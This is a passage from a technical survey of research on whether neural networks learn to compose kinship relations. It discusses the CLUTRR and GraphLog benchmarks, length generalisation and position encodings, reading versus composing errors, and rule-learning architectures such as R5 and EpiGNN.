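| Original, other lengths | none | none | 0.1–0.8% | 21–36% |
| Familiar names | 2% at length 2, none above | 0–2% | 6–15% | 100% |
| Placeholders | 16% at length 2, none above | 51–73% | 100% | 100% |

Without such a table, a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from unfamiliar chains or from unfamiliar names. The table is also needed to interpret high scores, since 99% on length 2 means very little if nearly every test proof was in the training data.

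In the last row, a "step" includes the people as well as the relations. With 20 placeholders, there are 6,840 ways to choose three people in order, so 62 rules allow about 424,000 different steps. A step can therefore be new even when its rule is familiar, so the finding that roughly half of the steps were new does not mean that the models had to invent half of the rules.

The figure for whole proofs has the same weakness. None of the longer test proofs occurred in training, but a proof counts as new even if it differs from a training proof only in its placeholders. The fourfold estimate gives about 16,000 chains of length 6, and a training set of 300,000 stories over three lengths could easily contain most of them. A model that ignored the placeholders and memorised chains might then do well at length 6. To rule this out, testers should publish the overlap both with names and for the bare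 relation chains.

### Longer chains are also longer inputs

A length split changes the length of the input as well as the number of compositions, because it takes more words to state ten relations than three. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) lists a sequence length of 30 for the training stories of the 2–3 split and 70 for its test stories. A model might therefore know every rule and still fail because it has never handled such long inputs.

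Recent work shows that this happens in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes all the words of an input together, so it needs a position encoding, extra information about where each word stands. With one kind, the learned absolute encoding, the network learns a separate set of numbers for each position. If no training input is longer than 16 words, the network never adjusts the numbers for position 17 onwards. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes such encodings as inherently undefined outside the training range.

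Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated the effect with a task that needs no reasoning. They trained a small attention network on inputs of 8 to 16 symbols to copy the symbol a fixed number of places before the end. With learned absolute positions, accuracy was perfect at those lengths but fell to about 7% on longer inputs, where chance was 5%. With a rotary encoding, which depends only on the distance between two positions, accuracy was still 83% at 48 symbols. It declined because the network spreads a fixed amount of attention over all positions, so the right one gets a smaller share as the input grows.

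So even when a model learns a very simple rule perfectly, its accuracy can collapse suddenly or decline gradually, depending on the position encoding. This makes a collapse just past the training length weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned the rules.

Family-relation tests show signs of the same problem. Gontier and colleagues' models became less accurate on longer stories even when the input included the correct proof, so that they only had to copy the answer from it. Sinha and colleagues added disconnected facts to test stories, which made the stories longer without changing the chain. Six of their seven models lost between 4 and 20 percentage points, although the cause could be distraction by irrelevant relatives rather than length.

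The length split is still useful because a tester can control for the effect of position encoding. The interpolation lengths already do this in part. A story of length 3 or 5 needs no more positions than the training stories of length 6, so position encoding can't explain a model's failure at those lengths.

Another control is to make the training inputs as long as the test inputs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes a related design that tests longer inputs separately from unfamiliar content. Its longer test inputs add positions that are never queried, but no new addresses to look up. A family-relation test could do the reverse by padding the short training stories with disconnected facts until they are as long as a story of ten relations. A test chain of length 10 would then require more compositions without using untrained positions. If the model still failed, input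 length would be an unlikely explanation.

It also helps to repeat the experiment with a different position encoding, although *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* notes that rotary encodings may also impair length generalisation. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that restored length generalisation by assigning random position numbers during training, so that the model had some practice with high numbers. In their own experiments, stretching or rescaling the learned positions after training did not help.

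Removing the prose takes away the long text, but a model can still tie what it learns to positions. Cagiano and colleagues trained classifiers on rows that recorded which relation stood at each position in the chain. The classifiers got 99% of their training examples right but only 10% to 16% of the longer chains, worse than with plain counts. When the rows combined counts and positions, blanking every position after the third did not change accuracy. The classifiers had learned what the first three relations predict in short chains and applied it to long ones. Adding 20 examples of length 4 per answer, instead of 20 more short ones, raised accuracy by 37 to 76 points at length 4 but by no more than 3 points at lengths 5 to 10.

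For comparison, Cagiano and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which applies the same weights to each relation in turn and so has no separate slot for the seventh or eighth. It got 90% right at length 4 and 53% at length 10, so the split is not hopeless for a model trained only on short chains. But the generation-and-sex shortcut would also get about 53% if the answers were equally common, so the score at length 10 is not evidence that the network composes relations.

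A model can also have too few processing steps for a long chain. Sinha and colleagues' graph network passed information between linked people for three rounds, moving it one link further each round. In a chain of ten relations, information about the middle four never reaches either person in the question. The network's final layers also receive a summary of the whole story, but that summary might not preserve the order of the links.

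One of Mohsenvand's networks is a clear example of this fault. It had learned to decide whether one person is another's ancestor, and needed two steps for every statement in the chain. It made errors on chains of four statements or more when Mohsenvand fixed the number of steps in advance, but was right on all 3,000 random test contexts when it ran until its state stopped changing. Testers should therefore try extra steps, where a model's design allows them, before concluding that the model hasn't learned a rule.

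## Text or graph input: separating reading errors from composing errors

When a model gives a wrong answer to a prose story, it may have misread a relation or composed the relations wrongly, and the answer alone often doesn't show which. Suppose a model reads the story of Frank's family and answers that Brett is Jim's uncle. It may have taken Brett for Frank's brother instead of his father. The chain would then be father, brother, brother, which leads to an uncle, so the model would have composed the relations correctly. Or it may have read all three relations correctly, worked out that Frank is Jim's uncle, and left out the last step, from Frank to Brett.

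With graph input, the model gets the relations as labelled links between people. It has no sentences to misread, so its mistakes must come from composing the relations. Comparing text and graph input separates the two kinds of error most cleanly when the same component composes the relations in both cases, but in the best-known experiments the text models and the graph model were different kinds of network.

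### The 2019 experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models on CLUTRR, six of which took the story as text. Two of these were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that read the story in both directions. One used attention to give some words more weight than others, and the other averaged them equally. A Relation Network compared the sentences in pairs, and MAC went over the story six times, updating a memory each time. The other two text models were BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and BERT with a trainable LSTM on top. The seventh model, a graph attention network, took the relations as a graph. It is a graph neural network that updates its description of each person with information from the people linked to them, using attention to weight each link.

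After training on chains of lengths 2 and 3, the graph model was almost always right on withheld chains of length 3. The best text model, BERT with the LSTM, was well below that. All the models, including the graph model, lost accuracy on longer chains. Adding chains of length 4 to the training data helped all the models, and the graph model most.

So reading can't be the only problem. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* reports that the accuracy of a graph attention network trained on lengths 2 and 3 fell to 39% on lengths 4 to 10. The generation-and-sex shortcut would get 56% if the answers were equally common.

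To test how much the wording mattered, Sinha and colleagues repeated the length experiments with the same paraphrases in the training and test stories. The text models then came close to the graph model. In the main text, the researchers conclude that unfamiliar wording had been holding the text models back. In the appendix, they suggest that the models were using the wording itself to get to the answer. Both explanations could be true. Many paraphrases cover two or three facts at once, so a model that recognises one from training can treat it as a single unit and skip a composition. The experiment also used only a fifth of the paraphrases, which left the models fewer wordings to learn. On long chains, the graph model's own accuracy was low, so matching it is weak evidence of success.

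In another experiment, they replaced the crowd workers' prose with simple stock sentences. The stories had chains of length 2 and 3, with the same type of noise fact in training and testing. The table gives accuracy for two of the three noise types: supporting facts, which form a detour between people on the chain, and disconnected facts, which are about other people.

| Model | Supporting, crowd-written | Supporting, stock | Disconnected, crowd-written | Disconnected, stock |
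|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 67% | 96% | 57% | 91% |
| Relation Network | 68% | 97% | 45% | 80% |
| MAC | 65% | 97% | 40% | 71% |
| BERT | 32% | 75% | 17% | 49% |
| BERT with LSTM | 57% | 88% | 47% | 79% |
| Graph attention network | 98% | 98% | 96% | 96% |

The graph model's scores stay the same because its input doesn't include the sentences. Three of the text models almost catch up with it when the extra facts are supporting ones, so most of the gap on short chains seems to have come from reading errors. The experiment didn't include longer chains, where the graph model itself has trouble.

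BERT's low scores need a separate explanation because, as Gontier and colleagues point out, Sinha and colleagues did not fine-tune their transformer baselines. BERT's weights stayed frozen, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained. On short stories without noise it got 37% right, against 58% for the LSTM with attention, which had no pretraining. Adding a trainable LSTM to the same frozen BERT raised the score to 67%. The 37% is therefore weak evidence of what a transformer can learn from these stories. But the lack of fine-tuning does not explain away transformers' weakness on long chains. In the later experiments of *Improved Logical Reasoning*, which included BERT and its successor RoBERTa trained on lengths 2 and 3, the purely neural text models still lost accuracy fastest as the chains grew.

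The 2018 prototype had come closer to a fair comparison of how well the networks compose relations, because both kinds got the same text. Sinha and colleagues gave the graph network a simple reader that took the words between two names as the description of how those people were linked. They trained each network on chains of a single length. After training on length 4, the LSTM was right on all test stories of length 4, 48% at length 5 and none at length 6. The graph network was right on 95%, 88% and 40%, respectively. At length 3, the LSTM was right on 37% and the graph network on 60%.

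The LSTM's results suggest that it memorised chains, since it was perfect at the trained length and poor at shorter and longer ones. But a score of zero is worse than guessing, so something else probably contributed, perhaps a different mix of answers at length 6. The graph network also had an advantage because its design specified which two people each sentence connected.

### Adding facts that the solver doesn't need

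In another test of the same models, Sinha and colleagues trained each one on clean stories of length 2 and 3, then added noise facts to the test stories. The original chain is still in the story, so a model that composes relations by rule should find the same answer. One type of noise, irrelevant facts, forms a dead end attached to the chain.

| Model, trained on clean stories | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
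|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 58% | 76% | 70% | 49% |
| LSTM with averaging | 53% | 64% | 76% | 45% |
| Relation Network | 49% | 58% | 59% | 50% |
| MAC | 63% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| BERT | 37% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| BERT with LSTM | 67% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| Graph attention network | 100% | 24% | 51% | 80% |

The graph model's fall from 100% to 24% is the most informative result here, because it shows that what the model learned from the clean stories depended on the shape of the graph as well as on the relations. Every training graph was a single line of people. A detour through Frank's sister Anna adds a second route from Frank to Brett, and the network had never had to combine information from two routes. The paper's text describes the graph model as unaffected by disconnected facts, but the table shows a drop to 80%. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a reported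 spread of about 20 points around the 24% and 17 around the 80%.

Training the graph model on stories with the same type of extra facts as the test stories fixed the problem. It scored 98% with supporting facts, 93% with irrelevant facts and 96% with disconnected facts. The training carried over unevenly to other types of story. The model trained with supporting facts scored only 50% when the extra facts were irrelevant. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use every path, which works badly when some paths are dead ends. Training with irrelevant facts carried over better, with scores of 77% on stories with supporting facts and 92% on clean stories. Researchers who use noise to test whether a model has learned rules should train on one type and test on another, because a high score on the trained type may only mean that the model has adapted to that type.

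Most of the text models, by contrast, improved when the story contained extra facts about its characters. Sinha and colleagues guess that these facts reveal the characters' sex. That fits the finding that disconnected facts, which are about other people, didn't help. It fits BERT's result less well. They suggest that BERT gained nothing because it already represents gender, but BERT got 37% right, so it would seem to have had plenty of room to improve.

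Errors in the data may also be part of the explanation. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* uses GPT-3 as the reader and applies hand-written rules to its output. On the original CLUTRR data, this system also did better on stories with supporting facts (83%) and irrelevant facts (75%) than on clean stories (69%). On new stories generated from the corrected version, the order reversed, with 97% on clean stories, 92% with irrelevant facts, 90% with disconnected facts and 84% with supporting facts. If the original clean stories contained more errors than the others, every reader would have scored higher on the others. But GPT-3 also had to work out each person's sex, so extra clues could have helped it as well.

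A tester could settle the matter by adding sentences that reveal only someone's sex, or by counting the answers that are wrong only in gender, such as "aunt" for "uncle".

Extra facts still lower the accuracy of much larger models. In *Less but Sufficient*, six of seven language models were 3 to 6 points more accurate on CLUTRR's unambiguous questions when given a compact set of facts than when given all the facts of the story.

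### A reader and a composer in one system

If the reader and the composer are separate parts, researchers can replace one without changing the other. DSR-LM, the system in *Improved Logical Reasoning*, uses RoBERTa as the reader. The program splits the story into overlapping windows of one to three sentences. For every pair of people in a window, the reader assigns a probability to each of 20 relations and to "no relation".

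The composer is a logic program that works with these probabilities. If the reader gives 0.9 to "Boyd is Frank's brother" and 0.8 to "Jim is Boyd's son", the composer gives 0.72 to "Jim is Frank's nephew" and can use that conclusion in the next step. Each composition rule also has a weight. With 20 relations, 8,000 rules are possible (two inputs and one output), so the system starts from the predictions of a language model, which fills in the blank in sentences such as "Mary's brother's son is her …", and then adjusts the weights during training. The whole calculation is differentiable, so training on the final answers corrects both the reader and the rule weights, and nobody has to label the individual relations in the stories.

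These are the results after training on lengths 2 and 3:

| Reader | Rules | Test lengths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | learned | 2–10 | 61.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92 hand-written | 2–10 | 61.3% |
| LSTM with older word vectors | learned | 2–10 | 40.4% |
| none (true graph) | learned | 4–10 | 98.8% |

Replacing the learned rules with hand-written ones barely improves the score, but giving the system the graph instead of text raises it by nearly 38 points, even though the graph test leaves out the two easiest lengths. Only 70 of the system's 92 strongest rules match the hand-written list, but CLUTRR requires just 62. So the remaining errors are nearly all reading errors. In one, the text places Christopher and Guillermina at a "father-daughter dance", and the system labels them husband and wife.

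The reader alone identifies 84.7% of single relations correctly. If a story of length k needs k correct readings and errors are independent, the whole system should get 72% right at length 2 and 19% at length 10, averaging about 40% over lengths 2 to 10. It does better than that, probably because overlapping windows give the reader more than one chance to identify a relation and because some misreadings don't change the answer. But its accuracy still falls steadily as the chains grow, even though it applies explicit rules, which is another reason not to take a gradual decline as evidence against rules.

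A reader trained only from final answers can learn to report false facts that happen to produce the right label. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared such a reader with general-purpose models prompted to extract the relations. The trained reader had not found the true relations in any of the CLUTRR questions that its system got right and a system with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as its reader got wrong. In one case Gemini read the story correctly, but the program had no way to derive the answer. The trained reader invented the fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then reached the official label.

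This sample is bound to contain many odd cases, since it consists of questions that a good reader got wrong. Still, it shows that a system with separate parts doesn't automatically separate reading errors from composing errors. Someone has to check the extracted relations against the true ones, as the DSR-LM experiments did for single relations.

A prompted reader avoids the problem because it never learns from the answers. Stein and colleagues' trained system got 40% on CLUTRR, while prompted readers with a hand-written program got between 15% and 79%, depending on the model. The GPT-3 system described above answered 363 of 400 questions on corrected CLUTRR stories correctly. Of the 37 wrong answers, 16 were on the faulty questions described earlier, and in the other 21 GPT-3 had misread the story. For example, it took a sentence in which Watt and Celestine ask their mother for permission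 to mean that one of them was the other's mother. None of the errors came from composing, as expected with hand-written rules.

Later systems also separate reading the text from composing the relations. Zhang and colleagues have a language model extract the graph and then reason along the path between the two people. Mohsenvand pairs the network that learned the whole rule table with a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model that reads the text. The combined system scores 64.6% on text input.

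### When both parts fail

Small language models have trouble with both reading and composing. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) tests three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The language model first extracts the facts from the story. A graph network trained on lengths 2 to 4 then predicts the relation, and the language model receives this prediction as a hint before answering.

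The graph network answered 60.7% of the test stories correctly when given the true facts, and 24.9% when given facts extracted by the language model. Composing errors therefore account for about 39 points of lost accuracy, and reading errors for another 36. The extraction step found about 71% of the true facts on average. If the missing facts were spread at random, a model that composed perfectly but needed every link would solve only about 18% of stories of lengths 2 to 10. The graph network did better than this, which suggests that it sometimes guessed correctly from an incomplete chain, although the missing facts may also have been concentrated in a few stories.

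The language models' own answers show how little they gained from having the reading done for them:

| Input to the language model | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 7.5% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| True facts, no story | 7.7% | 19.1% | 15.8% |
| Story and the graph network's hint | 12.6% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Story and the correct answer as a hint | 34.2% | 62.8% | 59.2% |

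Kelesis and colleagues attribute much of the failure to extracting facts from the story, which is a reasonable explanation for the graph network but fits the language models less well. Replacing the story with a perfect list of facts raised the language models' scores by at most three points, so they could not compose the relations even when there was nothing to misread. The smallest language model scored barely above chance with either input.

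The last row points to a third kind of error. These models were often wrong even when the prompt contained the correct relation, so that they could have answered without reading the story or composing anything. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma would have scored higher by repeating the graph network's prediction every time. The models may have given the hint too little weight, mixed up the direction of the relation, or failed to answer in the required form. Before attributing a model's mistakes to reading or composing, a tester should check that it can repeat an answer given in the prompt.

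With extracted facts, most set-ups scored about 5% or less on chains of length 2 and did best at lengths 3 and 4. Facts missing at random should hurt the shortest chains least, so something else must be lowering the scores at length 2.

Researchers can also supply the rules and leave the reading to the model. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023), language models worked out composition rules from a version of CLUTRR that lists the relations as symbols, then tackled the prose version with those rules in the prompt. GPT-4 became more accurate on the prose stories, so some of its earlier mistakes had come from wrong rules. GPT-3.5 did not improve significantly, because many of its mistakes had other causes.

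## Models built to compose relations

The graph attention network of 2019 lost accuracy on long chains even though it received every relation as a labelled link rather than in prose. Several research groups responded by designing networks specifically to compose relations. These networks also take graph input, and the best are almost as accurate on chains of ten relations as on chains of five. The networks differ in where they store the composition rules and how they select which relations to combine first.

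### Working backwards from the answer

CLUTRR's program uses backward chaining to build a story from a conclusion. A theorem prover uses the same method to check a conclusion. To find out whether Brett is Jim's grandfather, the prover first looks for that claim among the stated facts. If the claim isn't there, it looks for a rule that could produce it, such as "a father's father is a grandfather". It then has to prove that somebody is Jim's father and that Brett is that person's father. It continues in this way until every claim it needs is a stated fact.

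An ordinary prover either finds an exact match or doesn't, so a training algorithm has nothing to adjust. In 2017, Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced neural theorem provers, which represent each relation and each person by a vector (a list of numbers) and measure the similarity of two vectors on a scale from 0 to 1. The relation "grandpa" can then match "grandfather". A proof's score is that of its weakest match, and a claim's score is that of its best proof, so training can improve the rules in small steps. The designer supplies only a template, in which one relation holds between X and Y if a second holds between X and Z and a third between Z and Y. Training finds the vectors for the three relations.

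Neural theorem provers are slow because they try every rule on every claim, and then on each of the smaller claims that result. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* introduces Conditional Theorem Provers, which generate a few suitable rules for each claim instead. In the simplest version, a set of linear functions turns the vector for "grandfather" into vectors for the rule's two conditions, ideally both "father". Another version builds the conditions only from relations that occur in the data, and a third looks them up in a learned memory.

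The rules that these provers learned from CLUTRR include several familiar ones: a child's child is a grandchild, a partner's child is one's own child, and a partner's parent is an in-law. To print the rules, the researchers replaced each vector with the name of the nearest known relation, so the printed rules look more exact than the ones the model applies.

### Collapsing a path pair by pair

Two other models work forwards from the stated relations. They take a path between the two people and keep replacing neighbouring relations with their composition until one relation is left.

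Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *R5*, treat this as a game in which each move merges one pair. Their model, also called R5, stores its rules in a dictionary. Each entry lists a pair of relations, the relation that replaces them, and a score for how well the rule has worked. R5 deletes rules whose scores fall too low. A neural network and a search procedure choose which pair to merge, and the dictionary supplies the result. The model receives a reward of +1 if the game ends with the correct relation and −1 if it ends with a wrong one.

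At first the dictionary is empty, so R5 uses placeholders. Suppose it processes the chain "father, brother, father", whose answer is "grandfather", and merges the last two relations first. The dictionary has no entry for a brother's father, so R5 labels the result P. It has no entry for a father's P either, but the story's answer is "grandfather", so R5 records that as the result. Later, a story with only two relations shows that a brother's father is a father. R5 then replaces P with "father" throughout the dictionary, which now contains the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, even though R5 was never given that rule by itself.

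A dictionary with one result per pair can give the wrong result when a pair has two possible ones. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* points out that an aunt's sister can be one's mother or another aunt. If R5 uses the wrong one, the mistake carries through the rest of the path. The paper's model, NCRL, slides a window of two or three relations along the path, scores how well each group fits together, and replaces the highest-scoring group with a weighted mixture of all the known relations, rather than a single relation. It also has a "null" option for groups with no name in the data, such as a brother's wife in a dataset without a sister-in-law relation.

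### Keeping a record for each pair or person

An ordinary transformer has one vector for each item. If the items are people, each person's vector has to record both what relations that person has and with whom. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, suspected that storing both in one vector makes it harder to learn rules that generalise. Their Edge Transformer instead has a vector for every ordered pair of people.

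To update the vector for Jim and Brett, the network uses every person who could link them. For Boyd, it transforms the Jim–Boyd and Boyd–Brett vectors, then multiplies the results number by number. It does the same for Frank, and learned attention weights determine how much each person contributes. Bergen and colleagues took the idea from logic programming, where the rule for a mother's mother applies only if the same person is the daughter in one fact and the mother in the other. Mohsenvand's network, which learned CLUTRR's whole rule table, also updates each pair's record through a third person.

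An Edge Transformer needs few rounds of updating because each round can join stretches of path that it has already computed. In principle, the number of links it can cover doubles with each round, from two after the first to sixteen after the fourth. The version for CLUTRR has eight rounds, all with the same weights. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) later gave a formal justification for using the design for systematic generalisation. The design scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people and the number of triangles with the cube.

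Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, designed a cheaper model, EpiGNN. It fixes one of the two people in the question, say Jim, and gives everyone else a single vector that describes how they might be related to him. The numbers in the vector are probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to 1. The network composes what it knows about one person with the next stated link by this formula:

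φ(f, r) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>i</sub> r<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>

Here f is the vector for the person reached so far, and f<sub>i</sub> is the probability that this person has relation i to Jim. The vector r describes the next link, and r<sub>j</sub> is its weight for relation j. The vector a<sub>ij</sub> contains the probabilities of the possible results when relation i is followed by relation j.

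Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to Boyd being Jim's father and 0.1 to Boyd being Jim's brother, and the next link is that Brett is Boyd's father. If training has set a<sub>ij</sub> correctly, "father, father" maps to "grandfather" and "brother, father" maps to "father". The formula then gives a probability of 0.9 that Brett is Jim's grandfather and 0.1 that he is Jim's father. When f and r are certain, the formula selects a single vector a<sub>ij</sub>, so these vectors form a table of rules that the network has to learn.

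The i and j stand for abstract "primitive" relations rather than family words, and training determines how each family relation is built from them. This lets EpiGNN represent a relationship that has no name in the data. For CLUTRR, it consists of eight small models side by side, each with eight primitive relations. Khalid and Schockaert's formula for its size gives about 5,500 learned numbers, at least a hundred times fewer than in the rule-learning models they compared it with.

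### Why the order of composition matters

As in Jim's chain, a solver can get stuck by composing relations in the wrong order. Khalid and Schockaert give a longer example, the chain "father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother". From the left, a father's father is a grandfather, his brother is a great-uncle, and the great-uncle's daughter is one's father's cousin, whom Khalid and Schockaert call a "great-cousin". If this relation never occurred in training, a model that works from left to right can't represent it, so it can't continue.

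The model can avoid this difficulty by leaving the first "father" until the end. From the father's point of view, his own father's brother is his uncle. The uncle's daughter has a brother, who is the uncle's son. The son's mother is the uncle's wife, so she is the father's aunt. A father's aunt is a great-aunt. This order uses the same six facts but does not require a word for a great-cousin.

The models differ in how they order the merging of relations. An Edge Transformer combines relations through every possible middle person at once, so it doesn't need an order. R5 and NCRL learn which pair to merge next. EpiGNN works through the path from both ends and joins the two results at each person in between. This is fast, but it doesn't cover every possible order.

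R5 provides the clearest evidence that choosing the order in which to combine relations is a separate skill from learning the rules. Lu and colleagues removed the network that guides the choice of pairs and tested the model on GraphLog, a benchmark with artificial rules. In one GraphLog rule system, R5 still found all the true rules, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 50%. In another, it still found 90% of the true rules, but its accuracy fell from 69% to 41%. Low accuracy on long chains is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is missing rules.

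EpiGNN depends less on order. When Khalid and Schockaert made it work from one end only, its average accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 99% to 94%, and its accuracy at length 10 fell to 82%.

### Accuracy on long chains

The table shows accuracy on CLUTRR chains of length 10. For comparison, it includes four networks with no special components for composing relations. Two of them, the LSTM and the convolutional network, read the graph's relations as a sequence.

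| Model | Trained on lengths 2–4 | Trained on lengths 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| R5 | 98% | 97% |
| EpiGNN | 98% | 85% |
| NCRL | 97% | – |
| Conditional Theorem Prover (best version) | 95% | 90% |
| Edge Transformer | 92% | 55% |
| Convolutional network | 92% | 70% |
| LSTM | 78% | 75% |
| Graph attention network | 68% | 45% |
| Graph convolutional network | 41% | 39% |

After training on lengths 2 to 4, the two ordinary graph networks score 99% and 94% at length 5, then decline steeply as length increases. R5 scores 99% at length 5 and 98% at length 10. At length 10, the graph attention network scores 68%, above the 56% estimated for the generation-and-sex shortcut, and the graph convolutional network scores below that estimate.

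Small differences in this table mean little, because the test set for the first column has only about 137 questions per length. The scores also come from several papers whose data don't quite match. The theorem-prover paper, which also supplied the scores for the LSTM, the convolutional network and the two ordinary graph networks, uses nine relation types that ignore sex, while Khalid and Schockaert count 22. Khalid and Schockaert couldn't reproduce the published results for the Conditional Theorem Provers, so they copied the original figures.

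In the second column, EpiGNN and the Edge Transformer were trained on about 35,000 stories and the other models on about 10,000. Both still scored well below R5, which suggests that the number of stories was not what limited their scores. Khalid and Schockaert suspect that the limit is the small number of distinct chains of length 3, from which a model that learns explicit rules can learn more.

### Did the models learn the rules, or did their designers supply them?

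There is a good case that these models learned the rules. They learned from examples alone that a father's brother is an uncle, and they apply this correctly in chains more than twice as long as any in training. For R5, anyone can check this in the model's dictionary. EpiGNN's vectors for the family relations also look roughly as a learned rule table should. Khalid and Schockaert found that most of them put nearly all their weight on a single primitive relation, although nothing in the training required this, and that the vectors for "grandfather" and "grandmother" had parts in common.

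Built-in rule templates don't guarantee success either. The Greedy Neural Theorem Prover, an earlier attempt to speed up neural theorem provers, has the same kind of templates as the Conditional version but considers only the closest matches at each step. After training on lengths 2 to 4, it got 52% right at length 10, and the results varied widely between runs. It didn't even fit its training data well.

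The opposing argument is that the designers had already solved the hardest part. A rule learner has to discover which relation each pair of relations produces. It also has to discover that such rules exist, that the result of one can be an input to the next, and that the same rules apply throughout the chain. All five designs build in most or all of these general facts about the rules. CLUTRR's two-relation stories then come close to listing the rule table, and good results on long chains follow from repeating a step that the designers specified.

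Khalid and Schockaert are open about this. They modelled EpiGNN on an existing reasoning algorithm and proved that, with the right settings, it reproduces a simplified form of that algorithm exactly. They also removed parts of the design one at a time to see which of them mattered:

| Version of EpiGNN | Average, lengths 4–10 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99% | 99% |
| One model instead of eight small ones | 94% | 85% |
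| Works from one end only | 94% | 82% |
| Vectors no longer have to be probabilities | 36% | 30% |
| More general network composes the relations | 29% | 31% |

Without the constraint, the network can still use probabilities, so the drop from 99% to 36% shows that training missed a good solution that was still available. Many solutions evidently fit the short chains, but most of them fail on long chains, and the constraint steers training towards one that works. Khalid and Schockaert report a similar problem with how EpiGNN combines information from different paths. The designer has to choose the method because the network can't learn it from the training or validation data.

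The convolutional network complicates this argument. It has no rule template or table, yet after training on lengths 2 to 4 it did as well at length 10 as the Edge Transformer. So a model can score 92% on this test without a design that composes relations. The network may have learned to compose them anyway, or it may have found shortcuts better than counting generations. Its fall to 70% after training on lengths 2 and 3 is a reason to suspect shortcuts, but the Edge Transformer fell further. The accuracies alone can't show whether either model learned to compose relations or found shortcuts.

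Both readings are partly right, because the models learned the contents of the rule table but their designers supplied most of the procedure for applying it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not object to this, since their complaint was that nothing in a network's design made it systematic. The results show that a network can fill in a rule table from examples, but they leave open whether a network without a built-in place for such a table would learn to compose relations.

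### Other rules and messier graphs

If the designers supplied the form of the rules, the models should do worse on problems that fit that form less well. GraphLog has 57 artificial worlds, each with its own set of composition rules. It is only a mild test of this prediction, because its rules have the same form as CLUTRR's and a single path is enough to find the answer. But its graphs are larger, often with more than ten links, and its data contain examples that break the rules, as if a family story said that a sister's mother is one's father.

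The table covers five of the harder worlds. The last row gives the share of the true rules that R5 found.

| | World 6 | World 7 | World 8 | World 11 | World 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | 69% | 75% | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| NCRL | 70% | – | 69% | – | – |
| EpiGNN | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% | 91% |
| Edge Transformer | 50% | 49% | 55% | 64% | 82% |
| Conditional Theorem Prover | 53% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 58% |
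| Graph attention network (GraphLog version) | 54% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 70% |
| *True rules found by R5* | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The models no longer get near-perfect scores, and the specialised designs lose much of their advantage. In World 8, the graph attention network is within five points of the best model and about nine points ahead of both the Edge Transformer and the Conditional Theorem Prover. R5 found all or nearly all of the rules in each world but still got between 16% and 33% of the questions wrong. It may have chosen uninformative paths or merged relations in a bad order, and some of the official answers may break the rules.

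Lu and colleagues also used GraphLog's generator to build a dataset with no chains of length 2. This is relevant to the objection about built-in rules because no training example stated a rule outright. The models trained on chains of length 3 to 5 and had to infer the rules from them. R5 found 70% of the rules and the Conditional Theorem Prover 30%, and their accuracies were 45% and 36%. The training set was also small, so the missing short chains may not account for the whole drop. Still, R5's 70% is better evidence of learning rules than its 98% on CLUTRR.

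### Problems that need several paths

In CLUTRR and GraphLog, composing the relations along one path gives one answer. Composing relations in space or time often leaves several possibilities, which only a second path can narrow down. Khalid and Schockaert built two benchmarks of this kind. One uses RCC-8, which has eight relations between regions, such as touching, partly overlapping and lying inside. The other uses the Interval Algebra, which has thirteen relations between periods of time, such as before and during.

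In one of their spatial examples, with names added for the regions, a meadow borders a pond that lies well inside a park. Some of the meadow must therefore be in the park, so either the two partly overlap or the whole meadow is inside the park. On a second path, the meadow contains a playground at its edge, and the playground is partly inside the park and partly outside. Some of the meadow must therefore be outside the park, so either the two partly overlap or the meadow contains the whole park. Partial overlap is the only relation that fits both paths.

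R5 and NCRL can't solve such a problem, because they choose one path and reduce it to one relation. EpiGNN can, because its vectors can represent several possible relations and it has a step for combining paths. RCC-8 distinguishes between lying inside a region with and without touching its edge, so each path in the example leaves three relations possible. Suppose each path gives each of its three relations a probability of one third. One version of EpiGNN takes the smaller of the two probabilities for every relation. Partial overlap then gets one third and every other relation gets zero, so rescaling raises the probability of partial overlap to one. Adding the probabilities and rescaling would instead give one third to partial overlap and one sixth to each of four impossible relations.

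Khalid and Schockaert trained their models on graphs with up to three short paths and tested them on paths of up to nine links. EpiGNN averaged 96% on RCC-8 and got 80% on the hardest setting, three paths of nine links each. The Edge Transformer also did well, especially on RCC-8, but fell behind on the hardest problems. R5 and the Conditional Theorem Provers were largely ineffective. Khalid and Schockaert gave them zero on paths of five or more links because they took more than 30 minutes to answer, so those scores don't measure how often their answers would have been wrong.

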